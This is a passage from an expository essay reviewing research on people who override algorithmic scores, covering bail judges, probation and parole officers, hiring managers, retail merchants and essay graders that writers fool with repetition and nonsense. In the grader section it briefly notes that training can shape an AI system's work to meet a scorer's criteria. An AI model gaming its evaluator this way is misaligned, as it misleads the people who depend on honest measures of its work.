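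Judges responded to the recommendation. People who scored just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. Sentences became longer than before for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores, but the researchers found no solid evidence that reoffending fell.

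Judges' leniency towards young people helps explain why. Young people reoffend more, so youth adds a lot to the score, but courts have long considered them less to blame. After the score was introduced, the chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

Leniency toward young defendants need not be a prediction error, so Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research, which compared judges' decisions with predicted risk alone, overestimated how often judges make such errors. They expect the same reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions, whatever the law says about the purpose of bail. Some departures from the score in Virginia were harder to justify. In the courts where the score had the most influence, judges were more often lenient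 to high-scoring white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score.

Leniency towards the young does not explain the main result on bail. If it did, judges should do about as well as the algorithm among defendants of similar age. Angelova and colleagues found that 84% of judges did worse than the algorithm among defendants aged 25 or younger, and 90% did worse among older ones. This leniency may have contributed to the judges' poor record against a lottery among older defendants, but judges also ranked people within each age group worse than the algorithm did.

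### Recommendations and public scrutiny

A judge can also follow a recommendation without believing the score behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction, using a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

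In another version of her paper, Albright suggests that a recommendation protects the judge's reputation, because a judge who followed the official advice can share the blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime. Judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than detaining someone who would have been harmless.

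This may also have influenced judges in the mid-Atlantic city. Release rates there fell by almost 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention, even though defendants just above and just below that point differed little in risk. The drop is weaker evidence than Albright's, because the displayed score changed from 5 to 6 at the same point.

Elections are another test of how judges respond to possible blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little throughout. The judges probably followed these recommendations more often because releasing a high-scoring defendant had temporarily become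 riskier for their careers, not because they trusted the algorithm more.

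## Probation and parole officers who change a risk level

Bail judges often decide a case in minutes, but probation and parole officers supervise people for months or years after a conviction. Someone on probation serves a sentence in the community, and someone on parole has left prison before the sentence ends. Officers use a risk score to decide how closely to supervise each person. A mistaken high score subjects the person to needless check-ins and restrictions, and takes up time the officer could have spent on someone more dangerous.

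Everyone under supervision lives in the community, so researchers can see who has a new arrest whatever the officer decided. This mostly avoids the selective labels problem that complicates research on bail. But the officer's decision may change the outcome, because closer supervision could prevent an offence.

### From points to a level of supervision

The US federal system uses a tool called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. An officer scores 15 items on a person's criminal history, education and work, drug and alcohol use, social contacts and attitudes. The total runs from 0 to 18 points. In the years that researchers studied, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high.

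Officers can change someone's risk level if they think the score doesn't reflect their risk. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) describes two kinds of override. A policy override applies to people with sexual offences, persistent violence, severe mental illness, or a long criminal record at a young age. Officers can make a discretionary override for any other reason, but they have to justify it in writing. A supervisor must approve both kinds, and under the policy, overrides should be relatively rare.

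The argument for allowing overrides is that an officer may know an important fact that the score leaves out, as in the broken-leg case. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) gives the example of a person with a high score who is physically incapacitated. But a policy override can be a precaution rather than a forecast about an individual. For example, federal policy recommended starting people with sexual offences at the highest level while the officer investigated them.

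### A small example of AUC

Most studies of these overrides compare the AUC of the risk levels before and after officers changed them. Suppose an officer supervises four people. Anna is rated high risk, Ben and Carl moderate, and Dan low. Over the next two years, police arrest Anna and Ben but not Carl or Dan.

To calculate the AUC, we pair each person who had an arrest with each person who did not. A pair counts as 1 if the person with the arrest had the higher risk level, and as a half if both had the same level. Anna ranks above both Carl and Dan, while Ben ties with Carl and ranks above Dan. The four pairs add up to 3.5, so the AUC is 3.5 divided by 4, or 0.875.

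Now suppose the officer had raised Dan to the high level because of a past sexual offence. Anna would only tie with Dan, and Ben would rank below him. The total would fall to 2 out of 4, an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

### Accuracy before and after the change

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight risk tools for adults and young people. Some of the studies reported separately on people whose risk level was changed. For these people, the pooled AUC fell from .674 (95% CI .638 to .711) before the override to .593 (95% CI .540 to .646) after it. The original levels ranked people moderately well, and the overrides removed almost half of the original levels' advantage over chance, which is an AUC of .5.

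The largest single study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), followed 259,571 people under federal supervision for two years after their first assessment. Officers changed the risk level of 27,480 of them (10.6%). The AUC fell for every type of override, but by very different amounts.

| Type of federal override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
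| Policy, for a sexual offence | 12,321 | .66 | .51 |
| Policy, for another reason | 1,931 | .63 | .60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | .67 | .63 |

The AUC fell most for sexual offences because 93% of the people in that group ended up at the high level. When nearly everyone has the same level, nearly every pair is tied, so the AUC must be close to 0.5. This is good evidence that the policy ranks people poorly by risk, but it is weak evidence about how well officers judge individuals. The smaller fall in the discretionary group is a better guide to their judgment.

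Orton and colleagues studied 40,539 people in the Canadian province of Ontario. Officers changed 15.4% of the risk levels, and the adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. In an earlier thesis on the same data, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), Orton found that the drop in predictive accuracy was significant for people with violent or sexual offences but not for those with non-violent ones.

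Any new arrest may also be the wrong outcome for judging an override for a sexual offence. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) reports that 44.1% of people with sexual offences committed a new offence of any kind, but only 3.7% committed another sexual offence. An officer worried about sexual reoffending could therefore look badly wrong when judged on all reoffending. In the Ontario thesis, the adjusted levels predicted sexual reoffending slightly better than the original ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Wormith and colleagues nevertheless found that overrides reduced accuracy most for people with sexual offences, because officers raised their levels too far.

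An AUC calculated only for people with overrides also can't show whether officers picked the right people to move. If officers raised everyone in that group by exactly one level, the order within the group and the AUC would stay the same, even if all of them were more dangerous than the score suggested. The pooled fall from .674 to .593 therefore shows only that officers ranked these people less accurately than the tool did. To find out whether officers picked the right people, researchers have to compare people whose level changed with people who started at the same level and stayed there.

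### Why officers raise levels

Officers' written reasons suggest that many overrides used no information the tool lacked. Cohen and colleagues classified the reasons for 11,502 of the discretionary overrides. Officers cited substance abuse most often, in 25% of cases. More than half of the reasons concerned things the tool already measures, such as drug problems, criminal history or employment. If a drug problem has already added points to a person's score, an officer who raises the risk level because of it counts it twice.

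Officers also raised some levels for reasons unrelated to the chance of a new offence, such as the extra work created when a person has to wear a location monitor or pay a fine. In *Betting Against the Odds*, Frechette and Lussier (2023) examined the records of 15,744 people in Quebec and found that overrides there were rare and concentrated in a few combinations of circumstances. They conclude that officers used overrides when they saw a mismatch between a person's predicted risk and how they thought the person needed to be managed. Such overrides serve an aim other than predicting risk, as does judges' leniency toward young people.

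### How often officers lower a high score

A reviewer corrects a mistaken high score by lowering it, but most of the overrides in these studies raised the risk level. In Ontario, 94.1% of the changes were upward. The table compares the federal and Ontario results with those of two smaller Canadian studies. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) examined 3,646 adults on probation or released from custody. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) examined 597 young people in a city region of Quebec.

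| Study | People | Level raised | Level lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, US federal system | 259,571 | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| Orton and colleagues, Ontario | 40,539 | 14.5% | 0.9% |
| Guay and Parent, Canada | 3,646 | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| Parent and colleagues, Quebec | 597 | 30.3% | 3.2% |

The federal tool placed about 22,000 people at the high level, and officers lowered the level for only 33 of them, or about one in 670. The pooled fall in accuracy is therefore mainly evidence about how well officers correct scores they think are too low. It can't be used to judge how well they would spot mistaken high scores, because officers in the largest samples rarely lowered a high score.

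Federal officers accepted almost every high score and overrode many low ones. This fits a wish to avoid blame or harm better than it fits algorithm aversion, or general distrust of the tool. Officers who simply distrusted the scores would presumably change them in both directions. Cohen and colleagues report that many officers want the system to err on the side of caution with people who have committed sexual offences.

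### What happened to people whose level officers lowered

The few federal cases are encouraging. Of the 33 people moved down from the high level, 6 (18%) had a new arrest within two years. The researchers selected a comparison group of people without overrides who were similar to those with overrides in score, age, sex, ethnicity and district. Their regression implies that nearly 40% of the people at the high level in this group had a new arrest. A gap this large would seldom arise by chance, though the 33 may have scored only just above the cut-off.

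Officers lowered the risk level of about 250 people, 175 of them to low. Of these 175, 9.7% had a new arrest. The tool had rated most of them low/moderate. Among everyone with an override, the new-arrest rate was 18.7% for people the tool had rated low/moderate and 7.0% for those it had rated low. The rate for the 175 was therefore closer to that of their new level than to that of the level most had come from. Their lighter supervision is unlikely to explain this result, because if it had any effect, it should have made new offences more likely.

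These 250 people are about one in a thousand of the sample. Officers needed a supervisor's approval and may have asked for it only when the case was obvious. They might not do as well if they questioned high scores more often.

Guay and Parent have a more balanced sample, with 144 lowered levels and 93 raised ones. They report that upward and downward overrides produced different results, which is a good reason not to pool them. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary of the study, the AUC fell for everyone with an override taken together, but that combined figure cannot show whether the 144 people whose level officers lowered were safer than their scores suggested.

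In the Quebec youth study, the AUC rose slightly after the overrides, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. Officers lowered the risk level of only 19 young people, all from moderate to low, so even a separate analysis of those cases would have told us little. A senior manager also told Parent and colleagues that youth workers had used overrides to adjust how much intervention a young person received, since the level determined how often the two had to meet. Parent and colleagues suggest that some workers may lower a level to spare a young person frequent meetings, which would not mean that the workers thought the score was wrong.

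### When supervision prevents the offence

The evidence on raised levels may be flawed, because effective supervision can make a sound override look like a mistake. In the earlier example, the officer raised Dan to the high level and Dan had no new arrest, so the override counted as a mistake. But Dan might have offended under light supervision, and the closer supervision might have prevented it. If he had been arrested, the tool's original levels would have had an AUC of 0.5, and the override would have raised it to 0.83.

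Supervision can also have the opposite effect, because an officer who sees someone more often may discover more offences. Cohen and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out arrests for technical violations, such as a missed appointment.

The researchers also considered whether effective supervision could explain the low arrest rates among people whose risk level officers had raised. They rejected this explanation because 15.0% of people with overrides had a new arrest, whether they were grouped by original or adjusted level. That argument fails because both figures count the same arrests of the same people, so they would be equal however well supervision worked.

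Their matched comparison is better evidence. Among people at the same final level, those with an override had less than half the odds of a new arrest. At the high level, 17% of people with overrides were arrested again, compared with nearly 40% of those the tool itself had placed there. Both groups should have received the same supervision. Unless officers in practice watched the people with overrides much more closely, the difference means that officers had raised many people's risk levels too far.

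This leaves open whether some of these people deserved a smaller increase. The 2016 study of 58,524 federal assessments found that people with overrides had new arrests about as often as others at the same original level, according to Cohen and colleagues' later summary. That finding fits two explanations. Officers may have raised the risk levels of people who were no riskier than their scores suggested, or they may have picked out riskier people, whose arrest rate then fell because of closer supervision.

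### Parole officers in Georgia

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) used records of people who left prison on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm gave each person a score from 1 to 10. It recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision, the strictest level, for 9 and 10.

The researchers kept the 8,352 cases with scores next to a cut-off (5, 6, 8 or 9). People on either side of a cut-off should be very similar, so a difference in their later arrests could show the effect of the supervision level. The researchers also say that officers were assigned to parolees at random.

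Georgia's officers lowered the level in 1,254 of these cases and raised it in 941. (One table in the paper swaps the two counts, but the averages in that table fit only the counts given here.) Officers lowered the level for about one in five of the people for whom the algorithm had recommended high or specialised supervision. The study is a much larger test of downward overrides than the federal one. The table below gives the share of people with a new arrest within three years.

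| Algorithm's recommendation | Officer followed it | Officer raised the level | Officer lowered the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% | 51.8% | – |
| High | 63.3% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Specialised | 68.1% | – | 66.6% |

Assamidanov and Powell estimate that, after adjusting for recorded differences, raising a person's risk level reduced the chance of a new arrest by 5 to 8 percentage points. Lowering it had no significant effect on that chance. They conclude that officers can identify people who benefit from closer supervision and can relax supervision for others without increasing crime.

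The evidence for the first conclusion is weak. The researchers' regression compares people whose level an officer changed with people whose level stayed the same. Officers chose whose level to change, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Random assignment would help if the researchers had instead compared people by whether their officer often or seldom raises levels, as the bail study did with strict and lenient judges.

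People whose level officers raised differed from those whose officers followed the algorithm. They were about a year older and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies, property crimes and drugs, which could make a new arrest less likely however they were supervised. They also had more convictions for violence and had spent longer in prison. The researchers adjusted for many of these differences, and the estimated benefit shrank from 8.0 to 6.0 points when they added criminal history. Unrecorded differences could account for some or all of the remaining benefit.

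Assamidanov and Powell reply that such differences should make their estimate of the benefit of supervision too low, because officers raise the level of people they consider more dangerous. But this assumes that officers are right about who is more dangerous, which the study was meant to test.

The results for lowered levels bear more directly on mistaken high scores. Officers lowered the level for about 20% of people recommended for high or specialised supervision, whether or not they were later arrested again. This is a selectivity of about 1, the same as random choice. A high score was not necessarily mistaken because the person had no new arrest, but officers who could recognise the safer people should have lowered their levels more often.

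The effect of supervision also complicates this result. If closer supervision prevents as many arrests as the researchers estimate, losing it should have raised the arrest rate by several points. The rate did not rise, so the officers must have chosen people who were safer than their scores suggested. If supervision has little effect on arrests, the equal rates mean that the officers chose no better than chance. The study's estimate of supervision's effect is too unreliable to show which explanation is right.

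Federal officers may have done better than Georgia's because they intervened less often. They lowered one high score in about 670 and seem to have been mostly right, while Georgia's officers lowered one in five near the cut-offs and showed no clear ability to pick out the safer people. This difference is what we would expect if, as Meehl warned, experts see too many broken legs, though the two systems also used different tools, levels and follow-up periods.

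## Managers who overrule hiring tests and stock-ordering systems

The federal and Georgia officers used different tools, but researchers who study hiring have compared managers at the same workplace who use the same test and differ in how often they overrule it.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that recruit for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers could not reveal the job, but say it resembles data entry, call-centre work or marking standardised tests. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. Early departures were therefore expensive, and the researchers used length of stay as their main measure of a good hire.

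### The test and its effect

Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes answering online questions about their technical skills, personality and reasoning, and about situations they might face on the job. An algorithm graded them green, yellow or red, based on which answers were associated with good performance among earlier workers. In the sample, 48% of applicants were green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Human-resources managers saw the grade alongside the usual CV and interview. Their firms encouraged them to use it but let them hire whomever they preferred.

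The grades predicted how long hires stayed. Among hires who had left by the end of the study, those graded green had stayed 122 days on average, those graded yellow 110 and those graded red 92. The firms introduced the test at different times in different workplaces, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare about 266,000 people hired with and without it, allowing for the workplace, the date and local unemployment. They estimate that the test made hires stay about 26% longer and raised the share who stayed at least a year by 7.5 percentage points.

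That is the effect of the test as managers used it, including the times they overruled it. The researchers then asked whether hires would have stayed even longer if managers had overruled it less often.

### Counting exceptions

An exception occurs when a manager hires a lower-graded applicant while a higher-graded one goes unhired. The researchers counted one exception for every such pair and divided the total by the largest number possible with the same applicants and number of vacancies.

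Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of three greens, which counts as three exceptions. Hiring both reds and one yellow would have produced 19 exceptions, the maximum. The exception rate is therefore 3/19, or 16%. Picking three of the ten applicants at random would give a rate of about 38% on average.

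After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from some 400,000 applicants. The average exception rate was 22%. Most managers followed the test to some extent, since 86% of hires came from applicant groups where the manager made fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced. But some managers consistently made many more exceptions than others.

### What the exceptions reveal

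A manager might make an exception because an interview revealed something the test missed, because an applicant shares the manager's hobbies, or because the manager overestimates how much an interview can reveal. Any of these reasons could lead to a high exception rate, but hires made for the first reason should turn out differently from the others. If managers made exceptions only when they had useful private information, those who made more exceptions would have more of that information and should get better hires from similar applicants.

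Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average had hires who stayed about 6% less time. This compares managers at the same workplace and adjusts for the number and grades of their applicants. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10%.

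The test also helped less in workplaces where managers often overruled it. Where managers overruled it at the average rate, the test increased how long hires stayed in the job by about 26%. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, the estimated gain was about 10%.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, not only because they know more. This conclusion is about managers as a group and allows for many good exceptions. In *The Hiring Revolution*, an interview published by the consulting firm Analysis Group, Hoffman says the pattern varied across managers and depends on how a firm designs its hiring process.

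Another result suggests that managers who rarely overrule the test choose their exceptions better. Greens and yellows stayed about equally long whether their manager made few exceptions or many, but reds hired by managers who made many exceptions left sooner than other reds. The researchers note that these managers may have been especially bad at picking good reds, or may have had weaker reds to choose from.

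### Managers with harder jobs to fill

In the bail study, the court assigned judges to defendants almost at random. Firms did not assign managers to applicants that way, so managers with high exception rates may have had a harder task. The records also show who was hired but not who received an offer. If a manager offers a job to every green applicant and they all decline, the manager has to hire yellow applicants and appears to have overruled the test.

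Suppose one manager recruits for an unpopular evening shift. More green-rated applicants turn down the job, which raises the manager's exception rate, and more of the people who accept it soon leave. Exceptions and short stays would then be correlated even if the manager had followed the test.

To reduce this problem, the researchers averaged each manager's exception rate over many months and allowed for the type of position. They also repeated the analysis using only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, which accounted for 84% of hires. Managers were less likely to run out of greens in these groups, and the result held. Greens can still decline offers, however, so the check makes the evening-shift explanation less likely without ruling it out.

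### Applicants who were passed over and hired later

A more direct test compares each applicant hired as an exception with the applicant the manager passed over. The selective labels problem usually makes this impossible, but managers sometimes passed over a green applicant one month and hired the same person later. If the exceptions were justified, the yellow applicants hired first should have stayed in the job longer than these green applicants.

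Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence against hiring reds is clearer. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, which summarizes an earlier draft of the study, gives these three differences as 8%, 24% and 17%, respectively.

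The passed-over applicants who were eventually hired may not be typical. They were still interested in the job at least a month later, perhaps because they had few alternatives, and people with few alternatives may stay longer in any job. The researchers found no link between the length of the delay and the quality of the hire, which makes this less of a concern. The comparison also leaves out any green applicant whom a manager correctly saw as hopeless and never hired, so it may miss some of the managers' best decisions.

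There is faint evidence that managers could recognise some of the weaker greens. Among all hires who had left, greens had stayed about 11% longer than yellows and 33% longer than reds. The passed-over greens had smaller leads over the people hired ahead of them. However, the figures for all hires are simple averages, while those for the passed-over greens are adjusted for the date and the group of applicants, so the adjustment may explain the difference.

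### Length of stay and other aims

Judging hires by how long they stay also favours the test, because the algorithm's designers treated turnover as a key outcome to predict. A manager might reasonably prefer a fast worker who leaves after four months to a slow one who stays for six.

For about a quarter of hires, at six of the firms, the researchers could use the number of tasks a worker completed per hour to check whether managers were trading length of stay for speed. Managers with higher exception rates did not hire faster workers. The estimate was slightly negative, and the data rule out all but a very small gain. This is good evidence against such a trade, though workers can also differ in ways that neither measure captures, such as the quality of their work.

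Managers may also have been trying to fill vacancies on time. An employee of the testing company told the researchers that recruiters always had such targets, for example to have 20 people start on 1 March. A recruiter with a deadline might hire a yellow applicant who can start on Monday over a green one who cannot. Some exceptions may therefore have served another of the firm's own goals.

Other research suggests that overconfidence also plays a part. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues with 754 managers. When the managers received feedback on the results of their own hiring choices, the share who let an algorithm decide rose from 34% to 50%. General distrust of machines does not easily explain this rise, because the feedback was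 about the managers' own performance.

### Merchants who keep products the system would drop

A retailer can test overrides more rigorously than an employer, because it can follow a manager's decision in some stores and ignore it in others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, report such an experiment at a car parts retailer. A data-driven tool recommended removing certain products from some stores. The retailer's merchants, who decide what its stores carry, could overrule the tool and keep the products.

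For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of the affected stores and the merchants' override in the rest. This avoids two weaknesses of the hiring study, because the stores were assigned at random and the researchers could see the results of both decisions.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered profits on mature and declining products. The gain on a typical growing product was roughly three times the loss on a mature or declining one, but there were too few growing products to offset the losses.

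We would expect this pattern if merchants' private information matters most where the tool has little data. A new part has a short sales history, and a merchant may know that the cars it fits are about to need repairs. For a part that has sold for ten years, the records already contain most of what anyone could know, so a merchant who keeps it in the shop is more likely to be reluctant to let it go than to have better information.

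But the tool had given these products low ratings, so the experiment tested whether merchants could spot products it had underrated, not whether they could spot ones it had overrated.

### Rejecting parts that the model recommends

Accounting researchers Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole examined overrides in both directions at a car-parts retailer and describe the results in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. A model predicted which of nearly half a million parts would sell in each store, since an average store has room for about 25,000. A handful of managers could overrule the model.

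In one product category, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. In 38% of all cases they overrode the model when they probably should not have, and in about 10% they accepted a recommendation they could have improved.

These figures allow a rough estimate of selectivity. Out of 100 recommendations, managers overrode 48. They corrected about 10 of the model's roughly 20 mistakes, but also overrode 38 of its roughly 80 sound recommendations, or 48%. Their selectivity was barely above 1, which is close to overriding at random. They made the right decision 53% of the time, whereas accepting every recommendation would have been right about 80% of the time.

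The researchers draw a more favourable conclusion, that managers add value when a part is new or its demand is volatile. That agrees with the merchants' success with growing products. But managers did not concentrate their overrides on such parts. The odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one.

The study also shows how someone else's distrust can affect a reviewer. Some of the stores belonged to independent owners. Managers said these owners were careful with cash and regarded the model as a sales ploy. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both kinds of store, but decisions not to stock a recommended part made up 37% of overrides at independent stores and only 7% at company-owned stores. Many of the rejected parts would probably have sold. Managers were rejecting these high ratings to satisfy the owners, whether or not they doubted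 the ratings themselves.

### Merchants who adjust the forecast

A more recent experiment was more favorable to human judgment. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, worked with an American car-parts chain whose algorithm forecasts demand for each part and then calculates how much to stock. The experiment covered 17,476 parts. For some of them, 24 merchants could change the forecasts before the algorithm calculated stock levels, and for the rest the algorithm used its own forecasts. The merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

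The researchers also worked out when such changes make forecasts more accurate. Let ε be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus true demand, and let η be the merchant's change. The error after the change is ε + η, and its variance is

σ²(ε) + σ²(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The second term is always positive, so a change made at random adds noise. Forecasts improve only if merchants' changes tend to offset the algorithm's errors enough to bring the covariance below −½σ²(η). A merchant with some private information can therefore make forecasts worse by changing them too much.

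In the experiment, σ²(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the merchants' changes reduced the variance of the error by about 1,768. When merchants raised a forecast by 10 units, it had been too low by nearly 9 units on average. Chance would not produce such a close match, though a few very large corrections could account for much of it.

The improvement was uneven. The table shows the average squared forecast error, adjusted for the number of stores.

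| Parts | Algorithm alone | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Higher-margin half | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Lower-margin half | 2.18 | 2.69 |

Merchants greatly improved the forecasts for growing parts, as the earlier experiment would suggest, but on average made no difference to those for established parts. They also improved forecasts for the parts that earned the most. Forecast errors increased for the lower-margin half, which may be due to chance, but merchants' changes did reduce profits on parts between the 20th and 40th percentiles by margin. The top tenth of parts accounted for about two thirds of the net gain in profit. Kesavan and colleagues attribute this partly to motivation, since merchants have more reason to think carefully about high-earning parts.

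These merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established parts, typically by 13% to 17%, so frequent overrides can be useful if they are small and well directed. In the 2020 experiment, merchants overruled the tool's final decision, which left no room for a partial correction. In this one, they supplied what they knew about demand and left the stock calculation to the algorithm. That difference may explain why the 2020 experiment found a loss and this one found a gain, but the two also involved different products and decisions. No experiment has compared both kinds of override on the same products.

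### Knowing when to depart from the algorithm

Merchants in both experiments helped when they had information the algorithm lacked and did harm otherwise. People may find it hard to tell the two situations apart. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which participants predicting demand tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, so they followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable private information and not closely enough when they had none. Telling them which facts the algorithm used reduced the problem, because they could then see what it had left out.

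Inconsistencies in an algorithm's output can also be a useful warning. In a field experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025), summarised in the same introduction, evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The combination did better than either alone in all four versions of the task, unlike the average combination in the meta-analysis of people working with AI. It did especially well when evaluators noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's results and used them to decide when to override it.

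Recruiters may learn to catch an algorithm's mistakes more readily when the algorithm is flawed. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters. People who use a very reliable system see fewer mistakes to learn from and have less reason to look for them.

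### Store managers and costs the system ignored

An override can also correct the algorithm's goal. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) studied five supermarkets whose managers received automatic advice on how much to order and when. Across 19,417 product-store combinations, managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

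The system's cost calculation left out the work of unpacking deliveries and shelving goods, which is harder to fit in on a busy day, and the extra sales a store can make by keeping its shelves better stocked. The researchers' results suggest that managers took both into account and improved on the system's recommended orders. An analyst who checked the managers' orders only against the system's calculation would count them as mistakes. The managers would have had good reason to change the system's orders even if its demand forecasts had been perfectly accurate.

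The managers' changes depended in a regular way on recorded facts, such as shelf space and the size of a case relative to daily demand, so the researchers could turn them into a rule for adjusting the system's advice automatically. The rule spread the work more evenly over the week than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. Because it included what the managers knew about handling costs, they no longer needed to correct for those costs by hand. Such a rule still cannot account for a broken-leg case, such as a road closure outside the store next week.

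## Essays and computer code that satisfy an automatic grader

A student can write an essay to score well with the program that will grade it. Of the sources of mistaken high scores described at the start, this is the only one where somebody shapes the case to meet the algorithm's criteria. Training can also shape an AI system's work to meet those criteria without anyone intending it. A person who reads the work may see that it is poor, or the features that raised its score may mislead them too.

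### How a program scores an essay

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, developed an essay grader called e-rater. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) describes a version that measured 11 features. Nine concerned writing quality, including grammatical errors, organisation and vocabulary difficulty. The other two compared an essay's words with those in high-scoring and low-scoring essays on the same question. ETS used regression to find the feature weights that best reproduced human readers' scores on earlier essays.

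These features are all stand-ins for good writing. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a statement by an American association of English teachers, describes cruder ones, such as word length for vocabulary and the number of sentences for the development of ideas. Good writers tend to use longer words and write more, so these measures can work as long as nobody writes to satisfy them. On ordinary GRE essays about a general issue, e-rater's scores correlated with a human reader's at about 0.79, slightly higher than the 0.74 between two human readers.

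### Writers who set out to fool the program

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, tested an early version of e-rater on people trying to deceive it. They invited writing experts to participate and told them how e-rater worked, including which cue words it looked for. The 27 people who responded included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists. For each of two questions, the researchers asked them for one essay that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower. Two trained readers scored the resulting 63 essays from 1 to 6 without knowing what each writer had intended.

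Twenty-six of the 30 essays meant to score too high did so. Eight of them received at least two points more from e-rater than from the readers, and three of those received at least three points more. Writers found it harder to get a score that was too low, and succeeded with only 10 of 24 essays.

The largest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times, or repeated one paragraph with a reworded first sentence and a few other changes. Other writers succeeded with rambling or illogical essays that used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

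The two readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other, but at only 0.42 and 0.37 with e-rater's. The program was therefore much less accurate than it is on ordinary essays, although the comparison is rough because the figure for ordinary essays comes from a later version of the program.

The readers never saw e-rater's scores, so the study shows that an independent reading exposes these tricks, but not whether a reader who had first seen a 6 would have overruled it. The study also cannot show how often the readers were wrong, because it used their scores as the standard for what each essay deserved.

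### Nonsense essays and memorised ones

Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program that writes incoherent essays full of the features that scoring programs reward. Several scoring programs gave these essays high scores. Most readers would notice the incoherence within a few sentences, because they try to follow the meaning.

ETS has added filters against such tricks. After the 2001 study it began sending essays with heavy repetition straight to human readers, and in 2018 its researchers reported a way to flag essays from Perelman's generator. Such filters catch only tricks that somebody has already recognised, much as programmers could correct the flaws in docking scores only after chemists had found the cause.

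Memorised essays are harder for a reader to catch, because a fluent memorised passage looks like good writing until the reader sees the same sentences from other candidates. A program that compares all the essays can find repetition that a single reader could miss. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, ETS also wrote variants of its questions that each ask about a specific aspect of a topic, so that a memorised answer would not fit.

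### Pairing the program with a human reader

Since 2008, ETS has used the e-rater program to check human scores on GRE essays, but e-rater's own score never counts towards the result. One person scores the essay, and if e-rater's rounded score is the same, that person's score stands. If the scores differ, a second person reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. If those differ by more than a point, another person scores the essay.

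ETS decided against averaging the human and machine scores because e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did, and an average would have included half of that difference. Later research suggested that e-rater penalized grammatical errors too little and gave too much credit for length.

In this system, any disagreement between the program and the first reader leads to another reading, so it does not depend on a reviewer's willingness to overrule a score. In the 2001 study, e-rater's score exactly matched a human reader's only about 34% of the time, so roughly two thirds of those essays would have gone to a second person. But an essay that misled both the program and the first reader would not be checked again.

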